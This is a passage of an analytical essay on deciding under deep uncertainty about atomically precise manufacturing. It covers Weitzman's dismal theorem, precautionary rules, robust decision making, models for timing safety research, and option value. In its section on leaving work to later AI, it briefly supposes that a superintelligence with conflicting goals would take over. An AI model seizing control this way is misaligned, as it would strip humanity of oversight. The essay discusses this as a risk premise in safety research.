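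His argument compares how fast disasters get worse with how fast they get rarer. He assumed that a little extra consumption is worth C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's level and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a little extra is worth four times as much to people who have lost half of what they had, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. The sum stays finite only if the probability of such losses shrinks fast enough to offset this. It does under a bell curve of known width, which has thin tails. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme losses are still rare, but their probability shrinks much more slowly as they get larger.

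Weitzman showed that not knowing how widely outcomes vary makes extreme outcomes more probable. Suppose that the growth of consumption (the logarithm of C) follows a bell curve, but people have only a limited number of past observations from which to estimate its width. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve called Student's t, which looks much like the bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of extra consumption rises exponentially. The exponential rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so an extra unit of future consumption has an infinite expected value. More data would make the tails thinner, but no finite amount would make this value finite, because disasters are rare and past observations contain few or none of them.

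Taken literally, this means that people today should give up almost everything for the slightest extra security. Weitzman avoided that conclusion by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which society could not survive. He calculated the minimum from λ, a measure of how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own end. For an individual, λ is roughly 100, so a person would want about 1% more consumption to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death. For a civilisation it is presumably much higher. Under the theorem, as λ rises without limit, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption does too.

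Weitzman calculated that, with η at 2 and λ at 1,000, a society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended life. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. So even without any infinities, the right sacrifice could be a third of consumption or nearly all of it, depending on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the modelling of climate policy, thought the theorem was much less general than it looked. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, argued that it needs conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, examined them in more detail:

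- Utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found this unrealistic. If $10 trillion would deflect a killer asteroid, a society with such preferences would pay it even if the chance of a hit were one in 10 to the power of a million.
- The tail must be fat enough for the society's degree of risk aversion. A fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite.
- The uncertain quantity must have no upper limit. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by at most about 12 °C, and a limit like that removes the infinity.

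Nordhaus also measured the tail of economic collapses, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The probability of falling to a fraction *y* of earlier output was roughly proportional to *y* to the power 4. For collapses of more than 70%, the power was about 2.4. Weitzman's infinity appears only if η is at least as large as this power. (Nordhaus put the threshold one higher, because he applied a condition for probability densities to figures for cumulative probability.) With η at 2 the sum stays finite, but for the worst collapses the margin of about 0.4 is smaller than the statistical error. Nobody can do the same check for APM, because there are no data on economies with nanofactories.

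Nordhaus's most useful point for decision makers is that the theorem does not include policy choices. If nothing could stop the worst asteroid, the expected loss might be infinite whatever people did, so the asteroid would not affect the decision. A national ban on APM research could likewise leave the expected loss infinite if the worst outcomes would come from another country that continued the research.

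Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the earlier of the two papers. He wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematical form he had given them. His original article had already argued that capping losses only replaces the infinity with a very large number that depends on the cap. The spread from 33% to 98% supports this argument. Nordhaus was right that nobody has shown that a real hazard meets the theorem's conditions, but a finite answer is of little use if it changes this much with an arbitrary choice.

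Weitzman's way of comparing hazards may be more helpful than the theorem. He asked how much people know about each hazard from experience and how much from prior principles. Astronomers have good data on asteroids. For genetically modified crops, he argued from the principle that mutation has already produced so many variants in nature that a gene people selected for their own purposes is unlikely to help a plant compete in the wild. There is no experience with APM, and the heat limit on grey goo is a principle that does not apply to the other dangers.

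### Precautionary rules

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a threat of serious harm can justify action before the harm is proved. Under the weak form that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In strong forms, uncertainty is itself a reason to act, and the people who propose an activity must often prove that it is safe. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), for example, activities should not go ahead when their potential harms are not fully understood.

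The weak form of the precautionary principle rules out a bad excuse for inaction, but it doesn't specify how much to do. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that critics find current versions of the principle too vague and ambiguous to guide decisions.

The best-known objection to the strong form is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that inaction has risks too. If a government bans a new drug because it might be dangerous, patients may die of the disease it was meant to treat. If any serious possible harm is enough to forbid a course of action, the principle forbids both the drug and the ban, and so gives no guidance. Sunstein thought that people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others. He proposed a narrower rule for cases where the worst outcome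 is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a reliable probability. A government should then take special care to prevent that outcome, while still counting the cost of its precautions and any new dangers they create. This works well unless both acting and not acting could lead to catastrophe, in which case Sunstein's objection to the strong form applies to his own rule as well.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, kept the strong form but applied it only to ruin, meaning harm from which a whole system cannot recover. They would forbid any action that might severely harm health or the environment worldwide unless scientists were nearly certain that it was safe, and its supporters would have to prove it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails here because later gains cannot offset ruin. An activity with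 a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin each time has a 63% chance of causing ruin if people do it a thousand times.

Their restriction answers part of Sunstein's objection, because most risks of inaction are local and recoverable. They would apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not to nuclear power, whose accidents they consider comparatively contained. Weitzman had also considered whether these crops could cause a catastrophe, and thought it extremely unlikely. So the rule gives a clear answer only once people agree that a harm could be both ruinous and spreading, which they usually don't.

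In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying maximin to every decision would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road. Gardiner borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls three conditions under which the rule is reasonable: the decision makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched disasters.

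*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle of this kind matches people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that several practices from navigation together match them better, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. This seems right, at least for ships. A captain in fog may post a lookout, slow down or steer well clear of the rocks, and posting a lookout is not just a weaker form of slowing down. Likewise, monitoring a technology is not just a weaker form of limiting it.

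People may concentrate on the worst case because they dislike unknown probabilities, or because they think worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes these two attitudes and argues that the second gives the precautionary principle a better foundation. Research that established the probabilities would remove the first reason for special caution, but some caution should remain if worse outcomes deserve extra weight anyway.

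### When the list of outcomes grows

All these rules compare outcomes that someone has already thought of. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø asked how a rational person's probabilities should change when she discovers an outcome she had not considered. When evidence rules out some possibilities, an ordinary Bayesian removes them and keeps the proportions among the rest. Karni and Vierø's "reverse Bayesianism" also keeps the proportions among the old possibilities when a new one is added. Suppose someone gives a technology a 60% chance of being helpful, 30% of making no difference and 10% of being harmful. If she then discovers a fourth possibility and gives it 20%, her old figures shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%, so helpful is still six times as likely as harmful.

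She cannot use the rule to decide whether the new possibility should get 20% or 2%. In 2017, Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet describe. Such a person acts as if she had given the unknown both a probability and a value, and the value reflects whether the unknown frightens or excites her. This makes the catch-all a proper part of decision theory. But the theory derives both numbers from a person's choices, so it can't help someone who is still trying to choose.

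The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson doubt that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities should always stay the same when someone thinks of a new one. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he suspects an affair. Another friend then points out that the two might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He should now think an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although he had considered both from the start.

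The debate over grey goo has a similar case. Freitas had already considered that defenders might respond in time or too late, but McCluskey's machines with a "stomach" should make anyone think a timely response is less likely relative to a late one. So Steele and Stefánsson are right that reverse Bayesianism fails as a general rule. It still seems a sensible starting point when a discovery has no bearing on the older possibilities.

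The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, also writing in 2013, tried to justify caution from experience. People cannot name what they are unaware of, but they can remember how often they have been surprised and see that others know things they do not, so they can reasonably expect more surprises. If surprises in a field have mostly been bad, a sensible rule of thumb is to prefer options whose consequences are well understood, even when a less familiar option seems better.

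This is a reason for precaution that does not depend on imagining a particular disaster. Its weakness is that it depends on which past surprises are counted. Someone who thinks of asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons will be more cautious about APM than someone who thinks of X-rays and antibiotics. A record of past surprises should also include unpleasant ones that came from leaving things as they were.

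### Plans that can survive a bad forecast

Robust decision making avoids much of this because analysts don't have to find the best option. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan and test it by computer in hundreds or thousands of scenarios. They look for the conditions in which it fails badly, change the plan to cope with them and run the scenarios again. They often measure failure as regret, the difference between how well the plan did in a scenario and how well the best plan for that scenario would have done. They prefer a plan whose regret is tolerable across a wide range of scenarios, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

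The computer can test only scenarios that someone has described, so the method does not remove unawareness. Analysts can reduce the problem by describing conditions without their causes. For example, they can ask how a plan would perform if a dangerous factory appeared with only two years' warning. A plan that works in that case is useful whether the warning is short because of a secret military project or because of a discovery nobody has imagined.

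### Applying the rules to APM

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, tried to work out whether APM would be good or bad on balance. They wrote its total value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The terms stand for general material wealth, the environment, military affairs, other surveillance, artificial intelligence, space travel, and everything else, including effects nobody yet knows about. The terms were not given numbers, as the aim was only to find their likely signs and rough sizes.

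They expected greater wealth to bring modest benefits, since extra goods add little to the lives of people already rich. The environmental benefits could be very large, because APM might make solar cells cheap enough to replace fossil fuels and supply the energy to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Like Snodin, they thought better weapons might replace nuclear ones, but terrorists and rogue states could also build powerful, easily hidden arsenals. Surveillance could help catch such people, but it could also help a dictator. Faster computers could leave people less time to make a rapidly improving AI behave safely. Space travel would benefit greatly but was less urgent.

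That left two large benefits, environmental protection and nuclear disarmament, against two large harms, rogue violence and more dangerous AI. The total seemed at first to be about zero. Umbrello and Baum leaned towards judging it positive, because climate change is a well-established danger and the others are more speculative. But they added that further study could easily reverse this, and they drew no definite conclusion.

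Their tie-breaker, which gives less weight to harms that are harder to estimate, is open to question. Weitzman argued that vague probabilities of extreme losses deserve more weight, other things being equal. Two people could therefore agree on every fact in the paper and disagree about the sign of V. Solar power has also become far cheaper since 2018 without APM, so part of the largest benefit may arrive anyway. Shvydun and colleagues also object that papers like this one treat APM as a single technology in its most extreme form. A slow, expensive version might have few of the effects in the equation.

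Umbrello and Baum declined to guess the value of X, the unknown effects, because an effect whose sign they knew would not be truly unknown. That is fair, but leaving X out of the total has the same result as setting it to zero. If the listed effects nearly cancel, even a small X would determine whether the total is positive or negative.

With the sign of V unsettled, the rules give the following advice.

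| Rule | Early study of APM | Restraint of APM now |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with a catch-all | Favours it if it is cheap and could change a decision | No answer without a value for the unlisted outcomes |
| Dismal theorem | Favours it, since knowledge can thin the tail | No answer if restraint has a fat tail too |
| Weak precautionary principle | Permits it | Permits cost-effective limits |
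| Strong precautionary principle | No clear advice | Both requires and forbids it |
| Rule of Taleb and colleagues | Permits it on paper | Favours it for machines that could copy themselves and spread |
| Gardiner's maximin | No clear advice | Favours it only if people can do without the benefits |
| Sunstein's rule for catastrophes | Favours it as a cheap precaution | Favours it only where it adds no comparable danger |
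| Reverse Bayesianism | No advice | No advice |
| Grant and Quiggin's rule of thumb | Favours it weakly | Favours it if similar surprises were mostly bad |
| Robust decision making | Favours it | Favours only limits that are easy to lift |

The strong principle contradicts itself here for the reason Sunstein gave. Umbrello and Baum noted that it could discourage APM research until people were sure that APM would not cause a catastrophe, or encourage it because APM might prevent other catastrophes. The dismal theorem has the same problem. Weitzman asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies, and admitted that he did not fully know. If building APM and going without it both have an unbounded expected loss, the theorem cannot rank them.

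Gardiner's conditions hold only in part. Nobody has reliable probabilities, and some of the military dangers are realistic enough to count. Whether people care little about the gains depends on which gains they have in mind. Umbrello and Baum doubt the value of extra wealth, which suggests that rich countries could do without more goods. Protection from climate change and nuclear war is harder to dismiss, because it would raise the minimum itself. Restraint could also have an unacceptable worst case if a state that ignored the limits built the first factory in secret.

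Taleb and colleagues' rule gives the clearest case for restraint, but it covers much less than APM as a whole. It would forbid anyone to release a machine that could feed and copy itself outdoors. No such machine exists, so following the rule would mean giving up almost nothing today. The rule would not clearly forbid a factory that needs purified chemicals and a power supply, or the protein and DNA research that might lead to one. It is harder to say whether easily copied factories that let many people make weapons count as a spreading harm. If they do, the rule would forbid much more.

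None of the rules gives a strong reason against a small amount of study, though study is not always worth doing. In the catch-all example, suppose that researchers search thoroughly for unlisted outcomes, find nothing important and cut the probability reserved for them from 5% to 2.5%. The break-even value of the unlisted outcomes then moves from −95 to −195, so the project would still be worthwhile if those outcomes were much worse. If the search was so poor that it would have missed most of them, the planner has no reason to lower the 5%.

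Robust decision making supports study for a more practical reason. A moratorium leads to great regret if APM turns out to be safe and useful, and so does doing nothing if a dangerous version arrives quickly. Employing a few researchers to watch the field and prepare limits that a government could impose later would cost little if APM proved safe, and would help if a dangerous version arrived quickly. Their work would help least if the technology arrived before anyone could act on their warning.

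## What safety work is worth when done decades ahead

Most of those rules permit or favour a little early study, but none shows whether a researcher should begin this year or in twenty years. The same hour of work can be worth far more at one date than another. In 2014 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gave one reason for doing such work late and four for doing it early. He was writing about threats to humanity's survival, with AI as his main example.

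His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that work done long before a threat is worth less because the threat's form is still unclear. Someone could spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, then learn that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same could have happened with APM. Anyone who designed safeguards in 1990 for the assemblers in *Engines of Creation* would have found much of that work irrelevant in 1992, when *Nanosystems* described a factory instead.

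Course setting is worth doing early because a group working on the wrong problem wastes less effort the sooner someone notices. Self-improvement, such as training or gaining political influence, is also worth doing early because its benefits last longer. The same is true of growth, which is work that increases how much others do later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and recruiting can do much better. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well lead to a hundred extra hours of work, though the rate would level off once the most easily interested people had joined.

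The last reason is serial depth, the number of research steps that people must do one after another, as builders must finish the first storey of a skyscraper before starting the second. Adding staff can't speed up such a sequence. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much. Both figures are his judgements, not measurements. If both are relative to an hour of later research, an hour of recruiting today is worth more than a hundred hours of specific research today. Ord therefore advised people to recruit, train and check their direction first, and to leave most research on particular dangers until later. He made exceptions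 for research that shows whether a danger is credible, or that gives a new field enough academic standing to attract people.

Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), gives two examples of such growth. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, for people who donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. MacAskill, who attended the seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, told 80,000 Hours that early foundational work on the problem of AI having the wrong goals had also had a large impact. But participants picked out these successes afterwards, and a fair estimate of the growth factor would also have to count the groups that started early and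 faded.

### When the date is unknown

Ord's argument is simplest if people know roughly when the threat will come. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) covers the case where they don't. If the threat arrives soon, only people working now can help, but if it arrives late, many people will have had time to work on it, and they will probably be richer and better informed. An hour of work aimed at early arrival is therefore a larger share of all the work done before the threat arrives, and it may matter more even if early arrival is unlikely.

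The value of an extra researcher-year of safety work depends on how quickly returns diminish as total work grows. Suppose that solving a safety problem could take anywhere from one researcher-year to a million, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Going from one researcher-year to ten then adds a one-in-six chance of success. Going from ten to a hundred adds another sixth, but takes ninety more researcher-years instead of nine. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total. One more researcher-year raises the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points if other people do ten, but by only about 0.007 points if they do a thousand.

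Cotton-Barratt called the early problem S and the later one L. In his example, S was human-level AI arriving within 20 years, and L was its arrival 20 to 70 years away. The value *v* of a little extra work on either problem depends on three things:

- *p*, the probability that people will face that problem
- *n*, how relevant work done now will turn out to be, which is lower when people are more nearsighted about the problem
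- *r*, the total relevant work that people will have done by the time they need an answer

Since *v* is proportional to *p* × *n* / *r*, the two problems compare as follows:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

This leaves out differences in how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty, but those differences usually matter little. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the ratio would change by at most a factor of two.

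Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Cotton-Barratt worked, gave him estimates. The last row of the table compares *h*, the work people had already done on each problem, which he used in a second model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
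| h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. The researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but in this model an extra hour of work on early arrival is still worth about three times as much as an extra hour on late arrival.

That model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later, which Cotton-Barratt did not believe. His second model assumes the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Someone who adds 1% to all the work so far then leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% is worth the same whenever the threat arrives. An hour adds a larger percentage to the problem that people have worked on less, so the comparison becomes

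v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)] = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Here an hour on the later problem is worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that early scenarios perhaps deserved more attention than they had received.

Even this modest conclusion depends on weak inputs. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If the value of extra work instead fell with the square root of the total, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the result would drop from 3.3 to about 1.0.

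He also noticed why people might neglect early scenarios even when they shouldn't. If a threat has a 1% chance of arriving soon, 99 times out of 100 it doesn't, and the work looks like a waste. Few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look silly afterwards. By the same reasoning, it doesn't follow that watching for APM was a mistake because nobody has built it since 1986.

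### The model applied to APM

*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022) gives enough guesses to try the first model on APM. This is only an illustration, because Snodin called his dates "very made up and not stable" and the other two factors have to come from the AI example. His guesses also cover any nanoscale manufacturing about as powerful as consequential APM. If something that powerful existed by 2040, he thought there was about an 80% chance it would not look like complex APM.

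Snodin gave a 4–5% chance that the technology arrives by 2040 and a 20–70% chance that it is possible at all. This calculation uses 4.5% and 50%. His median arrival date if the technology is possible is 2110, so the chance of arrival by then is half of 50%, or 25%. Subtracting the 4.5% leaves 20.5% for 2040 to 2110. The probability ratio, 4.5/20.5, is again 0.22, so the model again gives 3.3.

But most of that 4.5% comes from futures in which transformative AI arrives first and then helps people build nanotechnology. Snodin thought, without much confidence, that work on nanotechnology would be far less useful in those futures, because so much else would change. He gave only a 1–2% chance that nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first. If we use 1.5% instead of 4.5%, the ratio falls to 0.07 and the result to 1.1.

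| Early arrivals counted | Later arrivals counted | Probability ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (4.5%) | All (20.5%) | 0.22 | 3.3 |
| Only those before transformative AI (1.5%) | All (20.5%) | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Only those before transformative AI (1.5%) | Half (10.25%) | 0.15 | 2.2 |

A funder should favour plans for early arrival if the ratio is 3.3. At 1.1, the two kinds of work are worth almost the same, and a small change in either borrowed factor would reverse their order. Which ratio applies depends on whether one thinks anyone can usefully prepare now for nanotechnology that arrives after AI.

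The second row is also inconsistent, because it leaves out arrivals that follow transformative AI when counting those before 2040 but includes them when counting later ones. Snodin gave no figure for how many later arrivals to remove. Removing half of them would give 2.2, and removing two-thirds, as in the early period, would bring the result back to 3.3.

Other people's probabilities would change the answer much more. One commenter on Snodin's post put the chance of arrival by 2040 without transformative AI below 1 in 10,000, arguing that no current research programme leads there and that success would take several breakthroughs in a row within about three generations of graduate students. With that figure, and Snodin's 20.5% for the later period unchanged, the result would fall below 0.01. Snodin replied that it is hard to be 99.99% sure of anything like this, since in the most extreme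 cases people usually find that one of their firmest assumptions was wrong. Daniel Eth, a former colleague of Snodin's, had guessed about 1%.

The growth model favours later scenarios for APM. Most existing work on its dangers isn't tied to a date, so *h* is about the same for early and late arrival, and the result is the probability ratio of 0.22. But the model assumes that attention keeps growing, and for APM it hasn't. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing once studied such questions, but Snodin knew of no recent work by either. He thought the Foresight Institute still had the equivalent of 0.2 to 0.6 of a full-time person in the area. Someone who recruits people to work on APM now can't assume that those people will recruit others.

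Both models help only with dividing a given amount of effort between scenarios where APM arrives early and scenarios where it arrives late, so they can't be used to decide how much total effort to put into APM.

### Waiting for a visible build-up

Snodin expects any serious attempt at atomically precise manufacturing (APM) to be obvious for many years, with companies and universities working on it openly, much as they now work on AI. Progress so far has been slow. IBM researchers moved single atoms with a microscope in 1989, and he thinks the technique has not improved much since. The first steps towards APM also have few commercial uses, so companies have little reason to hurry. This is a reason to wait, because people who start when the build-up begins will know much more about what they are preparing for.

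His main reason for not waiting completely was serial depth, meaning that some steps can't start until others are done. New researchers need time to learn the subject, and someone has to work out the basic concepts first. He also thought there could be some value in being among the first to act once progress speeds up. So he recommended doing a little foundational work, monitoring progress and being ready to do much more. He wanted two or three people working half-time within three years, and suggested perhaps four full-time equivalents within five. For someone equally suited to work on nanotechnology, AI safety, AI governance or biological risks, he would have ranked nanotechnology last by a small margin.

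One of his proposed projects is to plan as if the technology were certain to arrive in 2032. The plan could go unused unless forecasts moved the arrival date closer, but writing it would give people practice. This kind of work on early scenarios requires very few resources, and the first model's results somewhat support doing it.

The weakness of this approach is that a long build-up is Snodin's median case, and an early arrival would probably not follow it. He points out that if the technology arrives within twenty years, progress must have been surprisingly fast. There would then be the least warning in the scenarios where, on the first model, an extra hour of work now may matter most.

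He names three ways it could happen. Work with scanning probe microscopes could prove much easier than it looks, AI that isn't transformative could speed up the relevant research, or transformative AI could speed up everything. When pressed on his 1–2% estimate, he said he mainly had the second scenario in mind.

More money could also shorten the warning time before advanced nanotechnology arrives. Peter McCluskey, who criticised Freitas's grey goo paper in 2000, commented on Snodin's post that people could probably build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in under ten years. He thought it would take about a billion dollars and an organisation at least as competent as the Apollo programme. That is 10 to 100 times what Snodin thinks well-directed work receives in a year, but a large state could easily afford it. McCluskey was more worried about a new cold war than about companies, which he doubted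 would try because their customers could use the first assemblers to design better ones and become competitors.

Secret work on APM would be hard to hide from people who already knew which researchers to watch. Snodin thinks that informed people would notice if the relevant academics suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. But Flyorov was an expert on fission and knew whose papers to look for. Shvydun and colleagues describe work on APM as scattered across specialised fields with no unifying discipline, so if a few protein chemists stopped publishing, it would be easy to miss unless someone had already listed the laboratories that matter. If progress is fast or secret, a small group already at work is worth far more than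 a plan to hire one when the signs appear.

### Newer forecasts for AI

Snodin's AI forecast is now out of date. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 16% chance of arriving by 2040. He multiplied this by a 50% chance that the nanotechnology is possible and a 40% chance that it would follow before 2040, to get about 3%.

Ord's median is now 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, whose median is 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI whom Ord also quotes, expects later dates, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The three definitions differ, so the dates are not directly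 comparable.

A median of 2038 makes the chance of transformative AI by 2040 slightly more than 50%. Replacing the 16% in Snodin's calculation with 50% raises his estimate of the chance that powerful nanotechnology arrives by 2040 with transformative AI from 3% to 10%. That is probably too high, since AI arriving in 2038 would leave only two years for nanotechnology to follow. But even 5% would be about three times his 1.5% estimate for arrival without transformative AI. So if powerful nanotechnology arrives by 2040, transformative AI will very probably have arrived first.

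In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has already helped. He cites RoseTTAFold All-Atom, a 2024 program for modelling and designing biological molecules, which are at the soft end of his gradient. The sceptical commenter on Snodin's post did not expect machine learning to help much with stiff machinery, because such machinery is so unlike the structures in the models' training data and because accurate simulation is hard.

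### Leaving the work to later AI

If AI is likely to come first, it may be better to let AI do the safety work too. A researcher with a highly capable AI assistant in 2040 might do in a week what would take someone ten years now, and with much better foresight.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set out a strong version of this argument before replying to it. Suppose people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If its goals conflict with ours, it will take over and other dangers will no longer matter. If its goals are compatible with ours, it can solve the other problems for us. Either way, only the AI itself is worth preparing for now. They accept that this reasoning is often right. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, doing more to search for drugs by hand today will help only until then.

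They reply that some work cannot wait. A danger may arrive before AI can deal with it. Some opportunities also close early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones they build later. Rivals may agree to share power while neither knows who will win, but a winner has little reason to agree afterwards. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn a subject before they can judge even good advice about it. Early work can also change who gets to use the most capable AI, and how soon.

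MacAskill and Moorhouse think APM will probably come late in any period of AI-driven progress, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. They would still like at least a few people to develop expertise, because nanotechnology could affect other problems. Snodin's advice is similar, but his reasoning relies on a long and visible build-up, while theirs relies on AI arriving first.

Their case for waiting depends on the order of events. They expect AI to speed up research most where progress comes from reasoning or simulation, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. This suggests that a hard nanofactory would arrive late, since someone would still have to build the devices and measure their error rates. The design of soft molecular machines could advance much sooner, perhaps before governments trust AI enough to take its advice on controlling them.

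Faster progress would also shorten the warning time that Snodin counts on. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the usual speed, a build-up that would have taken twenty years would take two. Better AI could analyse the danger within that time, but parliaments would still need time to debate, and rival states to decide whether they trusted each other's inspectors.

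Slow preparation can be worthwhile even if AI might overtake it. In the same essay, Ord considers writing a book that would take about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July 2026, he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. That would still be a small loss if the project could do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives.

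Training experts on APM fits this description. A doctorate in a relevant science and a few years of experience in arms control might take ten years altogether. Someone would have to start training by 2028 to be ready by 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI.

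## How fast to let a technology grow while its harms are still being learned

Once a working version of APM existed, those experts would have to advise on how widely to use it before anyone knew what harm it could do. Economists have studied this kind of decision since 1974, first for forests and roads and more recently for AI. Their answers depend mainly on whether people can stop using a technology after adopting it, and whether they can discover its harms without using it.

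Suppose that a new technology earns 10 this year if everyone adopts it now. Next year it has a 0.8 chance of earning another 10 and a 0.2 chance of losing 60. Nobody can go back after adopting it. Adopting it now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6

Adopting the technology now is worth 6, which is better than never adopting it, worth 0. But if everyone will know by next year whether the technology is harmful, waiting is better still. A society that waits gives up this year's 10, then adopts the technology only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

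Waiting does better because of option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open until people know more. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but once they build it they can't get the old forest back. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often. This is true even if they don't mind risk, as in the example above, where waiting has the better average outcome.

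Waiting is only useful if someone learns something in the meantime. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the society learns the truth by next year. If it doesn't, adopting the technology next year has an expected value of 8 − 12 = −4, so the society would not adopt it and would get nothing. Waiting is then worth half of 8, or 4, which is less than the 6 from adopting now. Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of learning the truth is above 75%.

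The answer also changes if people can learn about the harm only by using the technology. A society that waits then learns nothing, so waiting is worth 0. It could instead try the technology at one-tenth scale, which earns 1 now and loses 6 instead of 60 if the technology is harmful. If a one-year trial is enough to show whether the technology is harmful, the trial is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8.

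| Choice this year | Value if waiting reveals the truth | Value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully | 6 | 6 |
| Try it at one-tenth scale | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Wait | 8 | 0 |

In the middle column, people learn about a technology's harms as time passes, without using it more widely (learning by waiting). In the last column, they learn only by building or using more of it (learning by doing). A planner who doesn't know which case she is in should choose the trial, since it is never more than 0.2 worse than the best choice. This assumes that people would learn as much from a small trial as from full use.

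### When better science justifies more caution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, showed that expecting science to improve is not always a reason to be more careful in the meantime. They imagined a good that might turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on how much of it people have used over time, as with carbon dioxide. They then compared two societies with the same beliefs today, where researchers in only one will learn more about the damage before the next period, and asked whether that society should use less of the good now.

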